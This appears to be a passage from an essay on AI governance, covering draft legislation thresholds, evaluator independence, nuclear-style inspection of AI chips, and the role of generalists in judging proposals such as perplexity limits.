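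Deciding whether a danger is "imminent" requires a forecast as well as legal interpretation. Evaluators may be able to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they would find it much harder to tell a court when somebody was likely to use the model that way. Depending on how a judge interpreted "imminent", the government might be unable to act on a danger that every evaluator agreed was real.

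According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill borrowed its figures from California's laws. California's SB 53 uses them to define the disasters that companies must plan for, while the draft used them to decide when the government may step in. A level of harm that makes sense for planning may be too high for emergency action.

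The draft also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Experience from finance does carry over here, because someone who knew the history of credit ratings could see the weakness in this clause without knowing anything about AI. The rating agencies that gave top grades to mortgage securities before 2008 were mostly paid by the firms that created those securities. Even if the fee for a rating didn't depend on the grade, an agency that wanted more work from the firm had a reason to grade generously.

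### Counting uranium and counting chips

A limit that binds several countries needs a way to detect violations, and people often look to nuclear arms control for one. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

Much of the IAEA's work is bookkeeping:

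missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors measure each item and check whether any shortfall is larger than measurement error could explain. They also need to know how large a shortfall would matter. For highly enriched uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month.

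Inspectors could keep similar accounts for AI chips. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A site that size needs tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide, and very few companies can make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for similar reasons that computing power is a good means of regulating AI.

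Arms-control specialists also know how to inspect a place whose owner wants to keep secrets. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk could check departing vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not study the production line. AI companies and their governments would want similar protection for their code and models.

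In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the material Iraq had declared. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later obtained wider rights to look for undeclared activity. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres on a government's list would repeat the nuclear inspectors' mistake.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because chips and models are harder to inspect than uranium. Weapons-grade uranium differs physically from reactor fuel, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. A chip training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one running a chatbot for customers. A finished model is a file, so somebody can copy it and send the copy abroad while keeping the original, which is impossible with uranium.

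The number of chips that matters also keeps changing. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, the 29,000 chips become about 3,200 after two years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of these controls. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies that obey a limit may keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then catch up very quickly if the agreement ends. Nuclear negotiators worry about the same thing when a country stockpiles enriched uranium, but inspectors can weigh uranium and have no comparable way to measure what a company's researchers have worked out.

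Biological weapons may be a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are, since the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The 1972 treaty that bans them still has no inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. A computer scientist who knew only about the IAEA's nuclear inspections could easily be too optimistic about inspections for AI.

### Putting the pieces together

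*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, is probably the most systematic attempt to list the technical skills that governance needs. They sort unsolved problems by task, such as assessing a system, verifying a claim or turning a principle into something engineers can carry out, and by whether the task concerns data, computing, models or the way people use them. They regard this technical work as support for political solutions, not a replacement.

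A list like this helps a government decide whom to hire. The best argument for generalists in AI governance is that someone still has to notice when a fact from one field makes a plan from another unworkable. Larsen and colleagues' analysis, published ten days after Pachocki's essay, covers training after the limit, ways to game the score, the need for technical auditors, the risk that unused algorithms leak, and the lack of an adjudicator. A specialist could have explained any one of these better but would have had less reason to look for the others.

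Generalists who combine other people's findings also inherit their mistakes. Everyone who discussed OpenAI's loss figures depended on data that OpenAI had selected and measured, and skill at synthesis would not reveal an error in the original test. The benefit of combining forecasts doesn't apply to plans either, because a plan may need a sound measure, an honest auditor and an enforceable penalty, and a mistake about any one of them can make it fail.

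A generalist's own values can also settle a question that the evidence leaves open. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite the flaws they list, because they already think it is "pretty clearly a good idea" to slow AI down. Someone who thought a delay would cause deaths by holding back new medicines, or would let a hostile country take the lead, could accept every technical point in their analysis and still reject the proposal.

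An experiment would help resolve some of the disagreements more than another analyst would. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, the commenter thought that a company could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thought that most other measures would be easier to game. An independent laboratory could have one team of engineers disguise a model and a second team try to detect the disguise. A regulator could use the result to judge how much to trust the measure, but not to decide where to set the limit.
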